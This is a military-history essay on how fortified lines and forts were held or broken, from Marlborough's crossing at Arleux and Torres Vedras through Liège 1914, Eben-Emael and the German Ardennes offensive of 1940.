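The best crossing near Bouchain was a causeway through the marshes at Arleux. Marlborough captured the small fort there in July, strengthened it, and left it with too few men. Villars retook and demolished it. Marlborough's admirers say he intended this, because demolishing the fort himself would have shown that he wanted the causeway, but he may only have made clever use of a setback.

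Marlborough then marched his army west towards Arras, openly inspected the French works there, and prepared for an assault in full view. Villars brought troops from other sectors to meet it. After dark on 4 August the Allied army left its camp and marched east. A separate force from Douai crossed the undefended causeway before dawn, and Marlborough's leading troops joined it the next morning, after marching nearly forty miles in about eighteen hours. Many of his men dropped out on the road. Villars realised what was happening some hours late and rode ahead with a few hundred cavalry, but could not stop the crossing. Marlborough lost hardly any men in crossing the line, which had taken a winter to build.

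Marlborough's feint meant the French took longer to respond. Breaking through at Arleux took almost no time, because the works there relied almost entirely on the army behind them, and that army was near Arras.

Marlborough then took 34 days to capture Bouchain, a small fortress just behind the line. It had about 5,000 defenders and could resist from any side, so he couldn't use a feint to draw its garrison to the wrong place. By the time it surrendered, on 12 September, the season was nearly over. Queen Anne, whose ministers were already negotiating with France, dismissed him at the end of the year.

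British troops withdrew from the fighting in 1712. Eugene continued without them and besieged Landrecies, one of the last fortresses in his path. He drew his supplies from a depot at Marchiennes along a fortified corridor, which his men reportedly called the road to Paris, and posted roughly 10,000 men at Denain to guard the middle of it. Villars pretended to march to the relief of Landrecies, turned away in the night, and overran Denain on 24 July while Eugene was too far away to help. The Allies lost between 6,500 and 8,000 men there, and then lost Marchiennes and its stores. Villars recaptured Douai, Le Quesnoy and Bouchain before winter. He had used Marlborough's trick against the Allies, who had built a fixed defence of their own and left their reserve in the wrong place.

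Vauban's biographer Falkner, whose book HistoryNet reviewed, thinks the fortresses were worth their price because they slowed Marlborough and Eugene even after great victories. The events of 1708 to 1712 mostly support him. The Allies advanced perhaps fifty miles in the four years between Oudenarde and Denain, while British voters grew tired of the war. Vauban had not planned on this political change, and the delay might have achieved nothing without it. France also needed an army that could still win at Denain.

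### Why the armies of 1814 did not stop

A century later, Russian, Prussian and Austrian armies entered France and marched past most of its fortresses, largely because they outnumbered the French by a margin Marlborough and Eugene had never had. The Allies brought about 300,000 men against France early in 1814, while Napoleon rarely gathered more than 80,000 in one place. The invaders could leave a corps, often of militia, outside each garrison and still outnumber him.

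Armies had also learned to move in separate corps on parallel roads and to take much of their food from the districts they crossed. They suffered for it in winter, but they no longer had to capture a fortress to store flour before each advance.

The French garrisons had become weaker. Napoleon had left around 100,000 men shut up in places such as Hamburg, Magdeburg and Danzig, far behind enemy lines. In France, recruits and national guards held many of the old fortresses, which were poorly stocked after years of fighting elsewhere. These garrisons could stay behind their ramparts but could seldom come out to threaten a supply line.

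The invaders also chose their route. In December 1813 the main Allied army crossed the Rhine at Basel, through neutral Switzerland, and reached eastern France far south of Vauban's double belt of fortresses. Marshal Blücher's Prussians and Russians crossed further north at New Year and left detachments to blockade Metz and other towns as they passed.

In late March Napoleon tried to use the fortresses as Vauban might have wished. He moved east to collect men from the garrisons and cut the Allied supply lines, but Cossacks captured a letter in which he told his wife of the plan. The Allied commanders decided they could accept the threat to their supplies for a week or two, and marched on Paris, which had no modern fortifications. They entered on 31 March, and Napoleon abdicated within days, while several of his garrisons were still holding out. The Allies were gambling that the fall of Paris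 would end the war. If the French government had gone on fighting from the Loire, they might soon have run short of supplies.

### Torres Vedras

In 1810 Marshal Masséna invaded Portugal with about 65,000 men to drive out the British and take Lisbon. That autumn his army, which was used to living off the land, met a fortified line that it could not go round. The British commander, Viscount Wellington, had expected such an invasion. On 20 October 1809 he had ordered his engineer, Richard Fletcher, to fortify the hills north of Lisbon, and Portuguese labourers had worked there in secrecy for most of a year.

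Lisbon stands on a peninsula between the Atlantic and the wide estuary of the Tagus. The forward line ran about 46 kilometres from the river to the sea. A stronger second line lay several kilometres behind it, and a short third line protected a beach where the army could embark if the defence failed. The lines consisted mainly of separate redoubts, closed earthwork forts on hilltops, placed so that their guns covered the valleys between. The builders also cut hillsides into steep faces, blocked roads and dammed streams. About 126 works with nearly 250 guns were ready when the French arrived, and by 1812 there were 152 works with more than 500 guns.

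Wellington put about 25,000 Portuguese militia into the forts, along with some gunners, marines and Spanish troops. This left nearly 60,000 British and Portuguese regulars free in the rear. Fletcher's men had built roads behind the hills for them, and signal stations could pass a message along the front within minutes. If Masséna massed against one valley, the regulars could get there before he broke through. Later lines that held, such as those at Kursk in 1943, also had strong reserves behind them.

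Masséna apparently learned of the lines only a few days before he reached them. His troops probed the outposts near Sobral on 13 and 14 October, losing fewer than 300 men, and he decided against a general assault. Most of the forts never faced a serious attack.

The battle of Bussaco helps explain what stopped Masséna at Torres Vedras. The same two armies had met there on 27 September, on a ridge about 180 kilometres to the north, where Wellington's position was also very strong. The French attacked it head-on, lost about 4,500 men to his 1,250, and then found a road round the northern end. Wellington had to leave within two days. At Torres Vedras there was no such road. Royal Navy gunboats patrolled the Tagus, and the French had no fleet to carry them past the other end. The closed flanks did more than any redoubt to halt Masséna, since they left him only the frontal attack that had just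 failed at Bussaco. The redoubts and the regulars behind them made that attack look hopeless.

After the lines halted the French, hunger forced them to retreat. They had no secure road back to Spain, and on 7 October Portuguese militia had retaken Coimbra behind them, capturing several thousand sick and wounded French soldiers. Eugene's army had been able to wait outside Lille because convoys supplied it from Brussels and Ostend, but Masséna's men had only what they could find. Wellington had ordered the people north of the lines to leave, drive off their animals, and destroy mills and any food they could not carry. Lisbon, meanwhile, received grain by sea.

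The Portuguese removed or destroyed only part of the food in the army's path, and French soldiers were good at finding hidden stores. Masséna stayed in front of the lines for a month, fell back to Santarém in mid-November, and remained there until early March 1811. By then he had lost about 21,000 men to hunger and disease. Portuguese civilians suffered greater losses, with estimates of the dead that winter running to 40,000 or more. Refugees crowded into and around Lisbon, and those who had stayed in the countryside lost their food to one army or the other.

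## Belgian forts and weapons their builders had not foreseen: Liège 1914 and Eben-Emael 1940

Masséna turned back at Torres Vedras because he had no way round the lines and no weapon that would have let him attack them head-on without heavy losses. In 1914 and 1940, German armies met Belgian forts on the routes they wanted to use. They took the forts around Liège in eleven days and Fort Eben-Emael in little more than one, largely with weapons and methods that the forts' engineers had not planned for.

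### The ring at Liège

The main railway lines from Germany to Brussels and Paris cross the Meuse at Liège. Belgium was neutral, and its generals counted on the other powers that guaranteed its neutrality to drive out an invader, so the forts at Liège and Namur had to hold the river crossings until help came. Henri Alexis Brialmont, the leading fortress engineer of the time, built twelve forts around Liège between 1888 and about 1892, in a ring 6 to 10 kilometres from the city and about 4 kilometres apart.

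Each fort was a low mound of concrete inside a ditch, with guns in steel turrets on top. Brialmont designed the concrete to stop shells from 21 cm guns, the heaviest an army could then move. The concrete was of poor quality, and because it had no steel bars in it, it cracked easily under repeated hits. The forts had no forced ventilation, so fumes from bursting shells could drive the gunners out.

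Brialmont had also planned trenches and small works between the forts, but the Belgians never built them. The forts' longest-ranged guns could fire 8,500 metres, but they still used black powder, and the smoke cut their realistic range to about 1,500. Two forts 4 kilometres apart would then leave a strip about a kilometre wide that neither could cover properly, and ravines hid more of the ground. The ring's defence therefore depended on the infantry in the gaps.

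### Eleven days in August

Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, could not leave the forts' guns able to fire on his supply lines. He planned to rush Liège with six brigades at peacetime strength, about 25,000 infantry, who would pass between the forts by night and seize the city, which had no wall. He expected about 9,000 defenders, but General Gérard Léman had around 30,000. According to an unsigned article on Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the Germans intended to march through Dutch territory at Maastricht instead if Liège had not fallen by the twelfth day of mobilisation.

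The assaults on the night of 5–6 August failed almost everywhere. The columns kept to the roads, hemmed in by houses and hedges, and came under fire from the forts and Belgian infantry. Some columns fired on each other. The northernmost brigade fought its way into the suburbs and lost 1,180 men before it got back to the Meuse. German troops blamed civilians for much of the shooting, and men of that brigade murdered at least 117 civilians between 4 and 7 August.

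One brigade got through. Erich Ludendorff, a staff officer who had come as an observer, took over when its commander was wounded, and by noon on 6 August he had about 1,500 men on the heights above the city. They had no contact with the rear and no fresh ammunition, and a strong counterattack might have destroyed them. But Léman believed he faced units from five army corps. That night he sent his field division west to join the main Belgian army before the Germans could surround it. This saved the division but removed the infantry who had held the gaps between the forts.

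On 7 August the Germans crossed an undefended bridge into Liège. Ludendorff drove up to the old citadel believing his men already held it, found himself alone with the Belgian garrison, and bluffed it into surrender. The attackers could now bring up guns behind forts that Brialmont had designed mainly to face outwards. Fort Barchon fell on 8 August, Fort Evegnée on the 11th and the other ten between the 13th and the 16th. On 15 August a shell reached the magazine of Fort Loncin, where Léman had his headquarters, and the explosion destroyed the fort. German soldiers found Léman unconscious in the ruins.

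### The big howitzers and the timetable

History of War's *Siege of Liege, 5-16 August 1914 (Belgium)* follows the usual account, in which Krupp's 42 cm howitzer decided the siege when it arrived on 12 August. The writer on Weapons and Warfare thinks this is a myth that suited both sides, because it let the Germans advertise a wonder weapon and the Belgians excuse a quick surrender. By his count, thirty-two mortars of 21 cm, the calibre Brialmont had prepared for, destroyed nine of the twelve forts, and only Loncin fell to the 42 cm guns. The Austrian 30.5 cm howitzers, which popular histories also place at Liège, never fired there, though four of them helped to wreck the forts at Namur a week later.

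His case is plausible even though he gives no name. The Germans had only two 42 cm howitzers that could travel by road. Each weighed 70 tonnes and took six to eight hours to set up, so they could hardly have dealt with ten forts in four days. Nobody is likely to prove the point fort by fort because, according to Sullivan's review of *Ten Days in August*, a British air raid in 1945 destroyed critical records of the German units, and the Belgian records were lost at Dunkirk. The book's author, Zuber (2014), considers the surviving accounts from both sides fragmentary and biased.

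If the 21 cm mortars did most of the damage, the forts failed against the calibre Brialmont had expected. The 1909 model had a recoil brake that kept it steady between shots, and it threw a 100-kilogram shell more than 9 kilometres. Observers close to the target corrected its fire by telephone. The concrete took many more accurate hits than he could have expected in the 1880s, some of them from the rear.

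Historians disagree about how long the forts held up the invasion. The Germans had allowed two days for Liège and needed eleven, but their main armies were still assembling for much of that time. Alexander von Kluck, who commanded the First Army, put off his march through Aachen from 10 to 13 August, and the online essay *August 15, 1914* counts this as a three-day delay. Karl von Bülow of the Second Army wrote that the high command had hoped to advance on the 13th and had to wait until the 17th. Sewell Tyng and Hew Strachan put the delay at about 48 hours, and Strachan's reason was that the German corps had not finished concentrating until the 13th. Wolfgang Förster pointed out that the armies still reached the line from Thionville to Mons ahead of schedule, which would mean no lasting delay. Charles Cruttwell thought that blown tunnels and bridges had delayed the Germans more than the forts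 had.

The fighting at Liège lasted eleven days but probably delayed the German advance by only two to four. Even that was useful, because British troops were still landing in France in mid-August.

### Verdun

French generals concluded from Liège and Namur that forts were traps. In 1915 they took many of the guns and most of the garrisons out of the forts around Verdun to strengthen the field armies. When the Germans attacked there in February 1916, a few small parties climbed into Douaumont, the largest of the forts, and captured it from about sixty men.

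The forts were much tougher than the generals had thought. From the late 1880s French engineers had covered the most important ones with a thick new shell of concrete and a layer of sand, which absorbed part of the shock. They used steel bars in later work. Douaumont survived months of heavy shelling, first by the Germans and then, once they held it, by the French. At Fort Vaux the garrison fought on in the corridors in June 1916 and surrendered mainly because it had run out of water. French 40 cm shells finally broke through Douaumont's roof in October, but by then the fort had sheltered troops for most of the battle.

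After the war, French planners decided that forts could work if they had reinforced concrete, living quarters and magazines deep underground, and steady supplies for the garrison. They built the Maginot Line on those principles. The Belgians reached a similar conclusion, although they had seen their own forts fail. They modernised the old ring at Liège and began a new fort to the north of it.

### A fort on the Albert Canal

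In 1914 the Belgians had no fort in the gap between Visé and the Dutch border, and a large part of the German army came through it. Fort Eben-Emael, which they began in 1932, closed that gap. It stood above the new Albert Canal, and its guns covered the crossings around the Dutch city of Maastricht, including the canal bridges at Veldwezelt, Vroenhoven and Kanne. The Belgians planned to blow the bridges and hold the canal only until British and French forces had moved up to the main line on the river Dyle.

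Eben-Emael had sixteen 75 mm guns and two of 120 mm. Engineers had tunnelled the barracks and magazines into the rock, too deep for any howitzer to reach. A cliff dropped to the canal on one side, and ditches, wire and bunkers protected the other sides. Horn (2014), in *Innovation and Daring*, puts the garrison at 1,322, and other writers put it at about 1,200, but only some 750 men were there on the morning of the attack. Half the gunners lived in the village of Wonck, 7 kilometres away.

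The fort's roof was a broad field of grass with gun positions rising out of it. The Belgians had dug no infantry trenches and laid no mines there. According to TracesOfWar's *Battle for Fort Eben-Emael*, their only air defence was a small battery of machine guns at the southern end. The planners had assumed that no attacker would reach the roof.

### Gliders and hollow charges

A German column would have had to cross about 30 kilometres of Dutch territory to reach the canal, and by then the Belgians would have blown the bridges. Transport aircraft were quicker, but Belgian listening posts would have heard their engines. The Germans therefore chose gliders, which could fly the last stretch almost silently after tow planes released them over German soil.

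Captain Walter Koch's assault detachment began training in November 1939. It worked from models, aerial photographs and picture postcards. According to Smith, a writer for Warfare History Network, it also had statements from German workers who had helped build the fort. The men practised on Czech fortifications that Germany had taken over. The American officer William McRaven interviewed the assault leader, Rudolf Witzig, after the war. He found that the pilots trained until they could take off at night and land on grass within fifteen to thirty yards of a target (quoted in The Objective Standard, 2011).

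The gliders carried a new kind of explosive, the shaped or hollow charge. An ordinary block of explosive spreads its force in every direction, mostly into the air. A shaped charge has a hollow in the face that rests against the target. When it goes off, the blast from the sides of the hollow meets in the middle and shoots forward as a narrow jet, concentrating much of the force on one small spot. Later designs line the hollow with thin metal, which the explosion turns into a far more penetrating jet, but the charges of 1940 seem to have been unlined. The biggest weighed about 50 kilograms, and TracesOfWar says such charges could pierce 18 to 30 centimetres of steel. According to Horn, the steel of the fort's turrets was 15 centimetres thick.

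Soldiers had to carry the hollow charges to the turret by hand, which is why the gliders mattered. Germans had flown gliders for sport in the 1920s, and engineers had known about hollow charges for decades, but the fort's designers had not imagined the two together. Israeli planners likewise did not foresee that Egyptian water cannon could breach a sand rampart in 1973.

### The morning of 10 May

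The Belgians had nearly four hours' warning. The fort received the alert at 00:32 Belgian time, according to Clayton Donnell's account, extracted in WW2 Today's *Eben-Emael*. Its commander, Major Jean Jottrand, had seen many false alarms and waited for confirmation, which came at about 03:00. He then sent the crews of the two machine-gun bunkers that guarded the roof to help clear the wooden barracks outside, because nobody expected infantry there. One gun turret's crew also helped, and returned to find their magazine locked and the ammunition lift broken.

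The gliders landed at 04:25. Eleven had set out with about 85 men, but two had dropped out on the way, one of them carrying Witzig. Sergeant Helmut Wenzel led the roughly seventy men who arrived. Within about fifteen minutes they had blown up or disabled most of the guns that could reach the bridges. They failed to break open the 120 mm turret and wrecked its gun barrels instead. Two of their targets turned out to be dummies, and one 75 mm turret kept firing until dive-bombers made its crew retract it.

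Other glider parties took the bridges at Veldwezelt and Vroenhoven. At Kanne the Belgians blew the bridge as the gliders came in, because Jottrand had ordered it when he saw an aircraft circling above him. German engineers should have reached the fort within hours, but Dutch troops had demolished the Meuse bridges, so the engineers arrived only on the morning of 11 May. The garrison surrendered around midday. The Germans had lost six dead and about twenty wounded on the fort, and the Belgians about two dozen dead and sixty wounded. The attackers lost another 37 dead at the bridges, 22 of them at Kanne.

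### What a better defender would have needed

German planners expected surprise to offset the Belgians' greater numbers for an hour at most. The attackers put the guns out of action in 15 minutes, and the first relief platoon did not attack until about six hours after the landing. The gunners from Wonck, less than two hours' walk away, took nearly ten hours to arrive because aircraft bombed them on the road. Even a well-placed reserve would have arrived too late to save the guns.

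Troops already on the roof could have saved Eben-Emael. Men climbing out of a glider are almost helpless for a few seconds, so a platoon or two with machine guns might have stopped the seventy attackers. Stakes and wire could have wrecked many of the gliders as they landed. These defenses would have cost very little compared with the fort. The Belgians had built two machine-gun bunkers to defend the roof, but their crews were moving furniture when the attack came.

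More anti-aircraft guns would probably have helped more against the dive-bombers that broke up Belgian counterattacks all day than against the gliders, which came in silently before sunrise. The neighbouring forts of Pontisse and Barchon shelled the roof, but the Germans sheltered in the bunkers they had captured. In the late afternoon the men from Wonck joined the relief platoon and pushed the Germans back to the northern end, until the platoon ran out of ammunition. A trained infantry company close by might well have retaken the roof, but the division along the canal was holding 19 kilometres, about three times its normal front.

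The fort would also have mattered less if the Belgians had blown all three bridges. After a thunderstorm set off the electrical charges on a bridge at Liège in August 1939, engineers had switched to safety fuse as a precaution, but it took longer to fire. The commander of a separate garrison, at Lanaken, was responsible for the two bridges the Germans captured.

Fort Aubin-Neufchâteau, a smaller and weaker fort nearby, held out until 21 May against infantry, artillery and dive-bombers. Comparing it with Eben-Emael slightly overstates its strength, because the Germans were already across the canal and could take their time, and their main thrust, through the Ardennes, had reached the Channel the day before.

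## How Germany came to attack through the Ardennes in 1940

The German tanks that reached the Channel on 20 May 1940 had come through the Ardennes, a belt of wooded hills in southern Belgium and Luxembourg. The German army had chosen this route for its main attack less than three months earlier. Its chief of staff, Franz Halder, had resisted the idea for most of the winter and had sent the officer who argued hardest for it to a post on the other side of Germany.

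### Halder's plan and Manstein's

On 27 September 1939, with Poland almost beaten, Hitler told the heads of his army, navy and air force that he meant to attack in the West. According to Rothbrust's *The Cut of the Scythe* (1988), Hitler wanted to begin by 20 to 25 October. The army had no plan for such an offensive and did not want one. Its leaders thought the infantry was much worse than in 1914, and the army was short of modern tanks. Halder and the army's commander-in-chief, Walther von Brauchitsch, stalled for time and even discussed getting rid of Hitler.

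Halder produced a plan on 19 October. The main effort would push the Allied armies back through central Belgium to the Somme. Germany would gain air bases against Britain and protect its industry in the Ruhr, but would probably not win the war. The plan resembled Germany's opening attack in 1914, and a second version ten days later kept the same direction. Hitler disliked the plan and suggested several alternatives, including one on 25 October that came close to the plan he later adopted.

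Erich von Manstein was chief of staff of Army Group A, which faced the Ardennes. In late October he began sending memoranda to Halder's headquarters, proposing that his own army group make the main attack. Its tanks would cross the river Meuse at Sedan, just inside France, and swing north to surround the Allied armies. His motives were partly personal. His commander, Gerd von Rundstedt, wanted a bigger role, and Manstein had hoped for the job that Halder got in 1938.

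Manstein consulted Heinz Guderian, who commanded an armoured (panzer) corps. Guderian proposed that the tanks drive straight for the Channel and cut the Allies' supply lines instead of turning north to fight them. Manstein worried about the long southern flank this would expose. Guderian persuaded him that a second attack, southwards, would keep the French too busy to strike it. Many generals thought Guderian too radical, so Manstein left his name out of the first proposals and toned down his idea. Halder and Brauchitsch rejected them anyway, and in late January Halder had Manstein promoted to command a corps in eastern Germany.

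### The papers at Mechelen

On 10 January 1940 a German major, Erich Hoenmanns, lost his way in fog while flying a light aircraft to Cologne and crash-landed near Mechelen-aan-de-Maas, just inside Belgium. His passenger, Major Helmuth Reinberger, was carrying orders for the airborne part of the invasion. Reinberger tried twice to burn them, but Belgian officers could still make out the outline of an attack on Belgium and the Netherlands. They sent a summary to the French commander-in-chief, General Maurice Gamelin.

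The German military historian Karl-Heinz Frieser disputes the traditional account that the crash ruined Halder's plan and forced Hitler to look for another. Hitler had already postponed the attack several times, and he did so again on 16 January largely because of snow. He told his chief of operations, Alfred Jodl, that day that the operation needed a new basis to secure secrecy and surprise. Frieser takes this as a request for a faster assembly near the border and argues that Hitler had no new direction of attack in mind. The plan of 30 January supports this reading, because it did not differ fundamentally from the earlier versions.

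The crash probably helped the Germans more by showing them what the Allies would do. When the Belgian warning came, Gamelin moved his northern army group up to the Belgian frontier, ready to enter. On 13 February Hitler told Jodl that the captured papers were a reason to attack at Sedan, because they must have convinced the enemy that Germany wanted only the Dutch and Belgian coasts.

### The order of 24 February

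By then two officers on Manstein's old staff had bypassed Halder to get his idea to Hitler. They described it to Hitler's army adjutant, Rudolf Schmundt, when he visited their headquarters, and he told Hitler on 2 February. Hitler ordered a change of plan on 13 February after hearing only a rough outline. On 17 February Manstein explained the idea to Hitler in Berlin. Hitler listened in silence, and afterwards said that Manstein was exceptionally clever but that he did not trust him.

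Günter Roth, in a preface to Frieser's history of the campaign, credits Hitler's intervention with getting the Ardennes plan adopted, according to Quarterly Review's *victory in the west 1940 accident or design*. Halder opposed the plan at first, though war games that winter showed the staff what such an attack might achieve. After the war, Halder claimed he had been considering Sedan since September 1939.

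Halder's order of 24 February put the main effort in the Ardennes. Twenty divisions, seven of them armoured, moved south to Army Group A, which then had about 1,750 tanks. Army Group B, which was to attack the Netherlands and central Belgium and draw the Allies forward, had about 800. Halder accepted the direction of attack Manstein had proposed, but not the speed Guderian wanted. Infantry would force a crossing of the Meuse, and the tanks would wait for more infantry to cross before advancing with it. His plan left out both the dash to the coast and the southward attack. Even so, most senior generals thought it far too risky.

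### Gamelin's advance into Belgium

French generals had decided in 1920 to meet the next German invasion in Belgium, because France had lost the farms, mines and factories of its north in 1914. They expected the Maginot Line, along the German border, to leave the Germans no other good route. After Belgium returned to neutrality in 1936, French troops could no longer enter until the Germans attacked, and would then have to race them to a defensible position.

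At first Gamelin chose a cautious advance into Belgium, as far as the river Escaut. In November 1939 he replaced it with the Dyle plan, under which the Allies would advance further east, to a line from Antwerp along the river Dyle to Namur and then up the Meuse. This line was 70 to 80 kilometres shorter than the alternatives and would keep more of Belgium out of German hands. The British and the best of the French troops would hold the open country in the north. The French Ninth Army would move up to the Belgian Meuse, and the Second Army would stay around Sedan.

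Under the Escaut plan, much of the French Seventh Army, which had some of the country's best and most mobile divisions, had stood in reserve near Reims, about 80 kilometres from Sedan. Gamelin now sent the army to the coast, and on 12 March 1940 he ordered it to continue to Breda in the Netherlands and link up with the Dutch. The French would have to travel 175 kilometres to reach Breda, and the Germans only 90. *Trying Not to Lose It* (Shuster, 2023) recounts that General Alphonse Georges, who commanded the north-eastern front, objected that the main German attack might come in the centre and that the new plan used up his reserve. Gamelin answered that he could not abandon the Dutch.

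Shuster thinks Gamelin was too preoccupied with counting divisions. Gamelin believed that Germany outnumbered him, and he wanted the 22 Belgian and 10 Dutch divisions on his side. He also feared that Britain might leave the war or withdraw its army if the Germans took the coast opposite. With the Belgians and Dutch, the Allies had 151 divisions against Germany's 135. But a division at Breda was some 240 kilometres from Sedan, and once it was fighting it could not easily leave.

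Gamelin still kept seven divisions in the centre, behind the Second and Ninth Armies, and more could come from behind the Maginot Line. Most of them stood where they could stop a German turn to the south-east, into the rear of the Maginot Line. French headquarters worried more about that than about a drive to the west.

### Nine days or three

French planning rested on the judgement that a large force could get through the Ardennes, but slowly enough for France to send reinforcements. In 1927 a French commission concluded that defenders could block the few winding roads with felled trees, mines and roadblocks, and that an invader would then still have to cross the Meuse, which is wide and deep there. Ng, in *The Twenty Years Armistice and the “Mechanical Force”*, repeats the common view that French leaders thought tanks could not get through. Some of them did talk that way, and Gamelin called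 the region Europe's best tank obstacle.

French planners expected a German force to take five to nine days to cross the Ardennes, and some thought it would need two weeks to reach the Meuse. But General André-Gaston Prételat concluded from an exercise he directed in 1938 that the Germans would need at most 60 hours to reach the river and a day to cross it. In the exercise, seven German divisions and two tank brigades attacked through the Ardennes, and the French side collapsed so completely that officers questioned whether to publish the result. In May 1940 the Germans reached the Meuse in 57 hours and began their main assault about a day later.

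The other planners reasonably assumed that the Germans would stop at the Meuse to bring up heavy guns and infantry. Halder made much the same assumption in his order of 24 February. Guderian did not intend to wait for the guns, because aircraft could replace them.

Since the planners were counting on having time, they gave the sector some of their weakest troops. By Ng's account, three of the worst divisions in the army stood where the main German attack came. The 55th Infantry Division, which held Sedan, consisted mostly of reservists over thirty, with few regular officers. The division had spent the winter building bunkers and moving between positions, and had hardly trained. When one lieutenant ordered firing practice with an anti-tank gun in a quarry, his superiors confined him for fifteen days.

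The division had 103 bunkers by 10 May, most of them unfinished. Some had no rear doors, and many gun ports had no shutters. The division received only 422 mines and did not lay all of them. In March a member of parliament, Pierre Taittinger, warned that the defences at Sedan were inadequate. The commander of the Second Army, General Charles Huntziger, answered that he saw "no urgent measures to take", according to Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector*. He may have become less sure by 11 April, when he asked for four more divisions to work on the defences, but headquarters refused.

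German aerial photographs showed so much construction along the Meuse that Rundstedt doubted whether Sedan was the right place to cross. Specialists examined the photographs and concluded that the bunkers were mostly empty shells. The French had no comparable information about the Germans, and their intelligence service did not notice that twenty German divisions had moved south.

### Through the forest

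The invasion began before dawn on 10 May. In the north, German airborne troops seized Dutch bridges and airfields and the roof of Fort Eben-Emael, and at half past six Gamelin put the Dyle plan into effect. The Seventh Army's leading troops reached Breda on 11 May, but German paratroopers held the Moerdijk bridges and cut them off from the main Dutch army. On 12 May Gamelin abandoned the Breda extension and ordered the Seventh Army back to cover Antwerp.

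Meanwhile, five armoured divisions under General Ewald von Kleist, including Guderian's three, were moving through the Ardennes, with two more on their right. Kleist's group had about 41,000 vehicles and only a few roads, and enormous traffic jams formed. Johann Adolf von Kielmansegg, one of the staff officers who had to supply the group, remembered having to get it to the Meuse in three days with no manual explaining how. At Bodange, near the Luxembourg border, a single company of Belgian light infantry delayed Guderian's leading division on the first day.

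Allied bombers could have done great damage to the German columns in the Ardennes, but most flew north, where Gamelin expected the main attack. By 12 May the main British bomber force in France had fallen from 135 serviceable aircraft to 72, with heavy losses in raids on the bridges at Maastricht. German fighters also protected the columns. Shuster notes that Allied units did report armour in the Ardennes in the first hours, but their commanders didn't recognise it as the main effort.

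Guderian's advance guard drove back the French cavalry and entered Sedan, on the near bank of the Meuse, on 12 May. Local French commanders assumed it would wait for the rest of the army before trying to cross.

### The crossings of 13 May

The Germans crossed the Meuse in three places, and they were much stronger at Sedan than at the other two.

| Place | German attackers | French defenders | Result by the night of 13 May |
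|---|---|---|---|
| Dinant and Houx | Two armoured divisions | Infantry of the Ninth Army, some of it still arriving | Footholds on the west bank |
| Monthermé | Two armoured divisions | Fortress infantry in steep, wooded country | A small foothold |
| Sedan | Three armoured divisions with an extra infantry regiment, about 60,000 men | The 55th Division and its neighbours, about 20,000 men | Three footholds, one of them deep |

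The northern crossing came first. According to Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail*, men of Erwin Rommel's division crossed at Houx before midnight on 12 May.

At Sedan the French had 174 guns to the Germans' 141. Guderian made up the difference with about 1,000 aircraft, which bombed the French positions for eight hours on 13 May. The bombing did little material damage but wore down the reservists' will to fight. Infantry and engineers then crossed in inflatable boats at about three in the afternoon. The popular historian Miskimon describes Lieutenant Colonel Hermann Balck's regiment crossing a few hundred feet of water in minutes under heavy fire.

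Of the six main crossings, one succeeded at once and another put a large force across after several attempts. Both were in the sector of Guderian's 1st Panzer Division, and the attack nearly failed elsewhere. The division on 1st Panzer's right crossed only after 1st Panzer's infantry had cleared the far bank. The division on 1st Panzer's left owed its bridgehead to two squads, one led by an engineer sergeant. Kleist told his superiors that evening that all three divisions were across, which kept them from interfering with Guderian.

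German engineers finished only one bridge over the Meuse that night, and the first tank regiment did not finish crossing until eight the next morning. So for about seventeen hours the Germans on the far bank were mostly infantry, in a sector where France had tanks and artillery within reach. During that time the French 55th Division fell apart as panic spread through it in the evening, and many soldiers fled before any German tank had come near them.

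### The counterattacks

General Henri Lafontaine, who commanded the 55th, counterattacked on the morning of 14 May, after German tanks had begun crossing. A stronger force under General Flavigny did not attack until the next day. French and British aircraft attacked the German bridges on 14 May, but in groups of only ten to twenty, and the British lost 30 of the 71 aircraft they sent.

Further north, General Gaston Billotte had sent the 1st Armoured Division towards Charleroi on 10 May. He hesitated until 14 May before ordering it south against Rommel, and it then had to push through roads full of refugees. Rommel's tanks caught it refuelling on 15 May. Its crews fought well, knocking out about 100 German tanks by one count, but the division was destroyed.

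The French had troops to send. Georges began calling up reserves on 11 May, and the French moved at least nine divisions towards the Sedan breach. Huntziger's army reported only two tanks lost to German aircraft. If the Germans had needed nine days to reach the Meuse, they would have arrived on about 19 May and found these divisions waiting, but they arrived on the 12th. On the 13th, with Germans across the river in three places, French headquarters still thought it too early to say where the main attack was.

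The French therefore responded slowly mainly because their commanders took so long to identify the main German effort. The Breda extension made things worse by putting the Seventh Army, the reserve that could have made up for a late decision, on the wrong side of Belgium. If that army had been at Reims, it would still have needed an order to march, and on 13 May nobody was ready to give one. But it could have reached the Meuse within a day or two of a decision, and it would have been much stronger than the French divisions that attacked one by one.

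The Germans kept their breakthrough time short by taking risks. Halder's order had envisaged waiting for infantry to fill the bridgehead, but Guderian turned west without them. On 15 May, at Chagny, one French rifle company with some cavalry and anti-tank guns held up most of 1st Panzer's tanks until Balck's infantry threatened its rear. By the next day the French had no continuous front west of Sedan. The French First Army had just beaten off a German armoured corps at Gembloux in Belgium, but on 16 May it had to retreat because of the breakthrough to the south. According to Churchill's memoirs, he asked Gamelin in Paris that day where the strategic reserve was, and Gamelin said there was none.

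### Plan, luck and numbers

After the war, the British writers J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart presented the victory as the triumph of *Blitzkrieg*, a new doctrine of tank warfare that they said Germany had learned partly from them. Few historians now accept this, since no such doctrine appears in the German army's pre-war records. Halder's order, which called for infantry crossings and long pauses, did not follow such a doctrine.

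Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (English edition, U.S. Naval Institute, 2013), the official German history of the campaign, presents both sides' plans as sound and the German victory as far from inevitable. Frieser called the German plan an act of desperation to escape a bad strategic position. He thought the campaign became a lightning war only on the Meuse, when Guderian and other commanders went beyond their orders. Robert Doughty, an American historian of the French army, also sees the attack as an old German style of manoeuvre with modern equipment. He credits much of the German success to the infantry at Sedan and blames much of the French defeat on a doctrine that had trained officers for a slow, centrally controlled battle.

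Unlike Frieser, Shuster considers the French plan the main cause of the defeat, because Gamelin prepared for one German move and had nothing ready for any other. The fighting partly supports both views. French troops reached the Dyle and held their own there, so the plan could have worked against the attack it was meant for. But it failed badly against a different attack, a danger Georges had warned Gamelin about. The plan is hard to call sound because it could succeed only if the Germans attacked where Gamelin expected.

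Ernest May argued in *Strange Victory* that the French lost because of an intelligence failure. In Shuster's summary, French intelligence had collected many signs of an attack through the Ardennes, but nobody combined them into an estimate of German intentions. May's argument explains the slow response well, but it doesn't show that better analysis would have changed the plan, since Gamelin had already dismissed the doubts of his senior commander. Commanders also had reports of the German columns from the first day and still moved without urgency.

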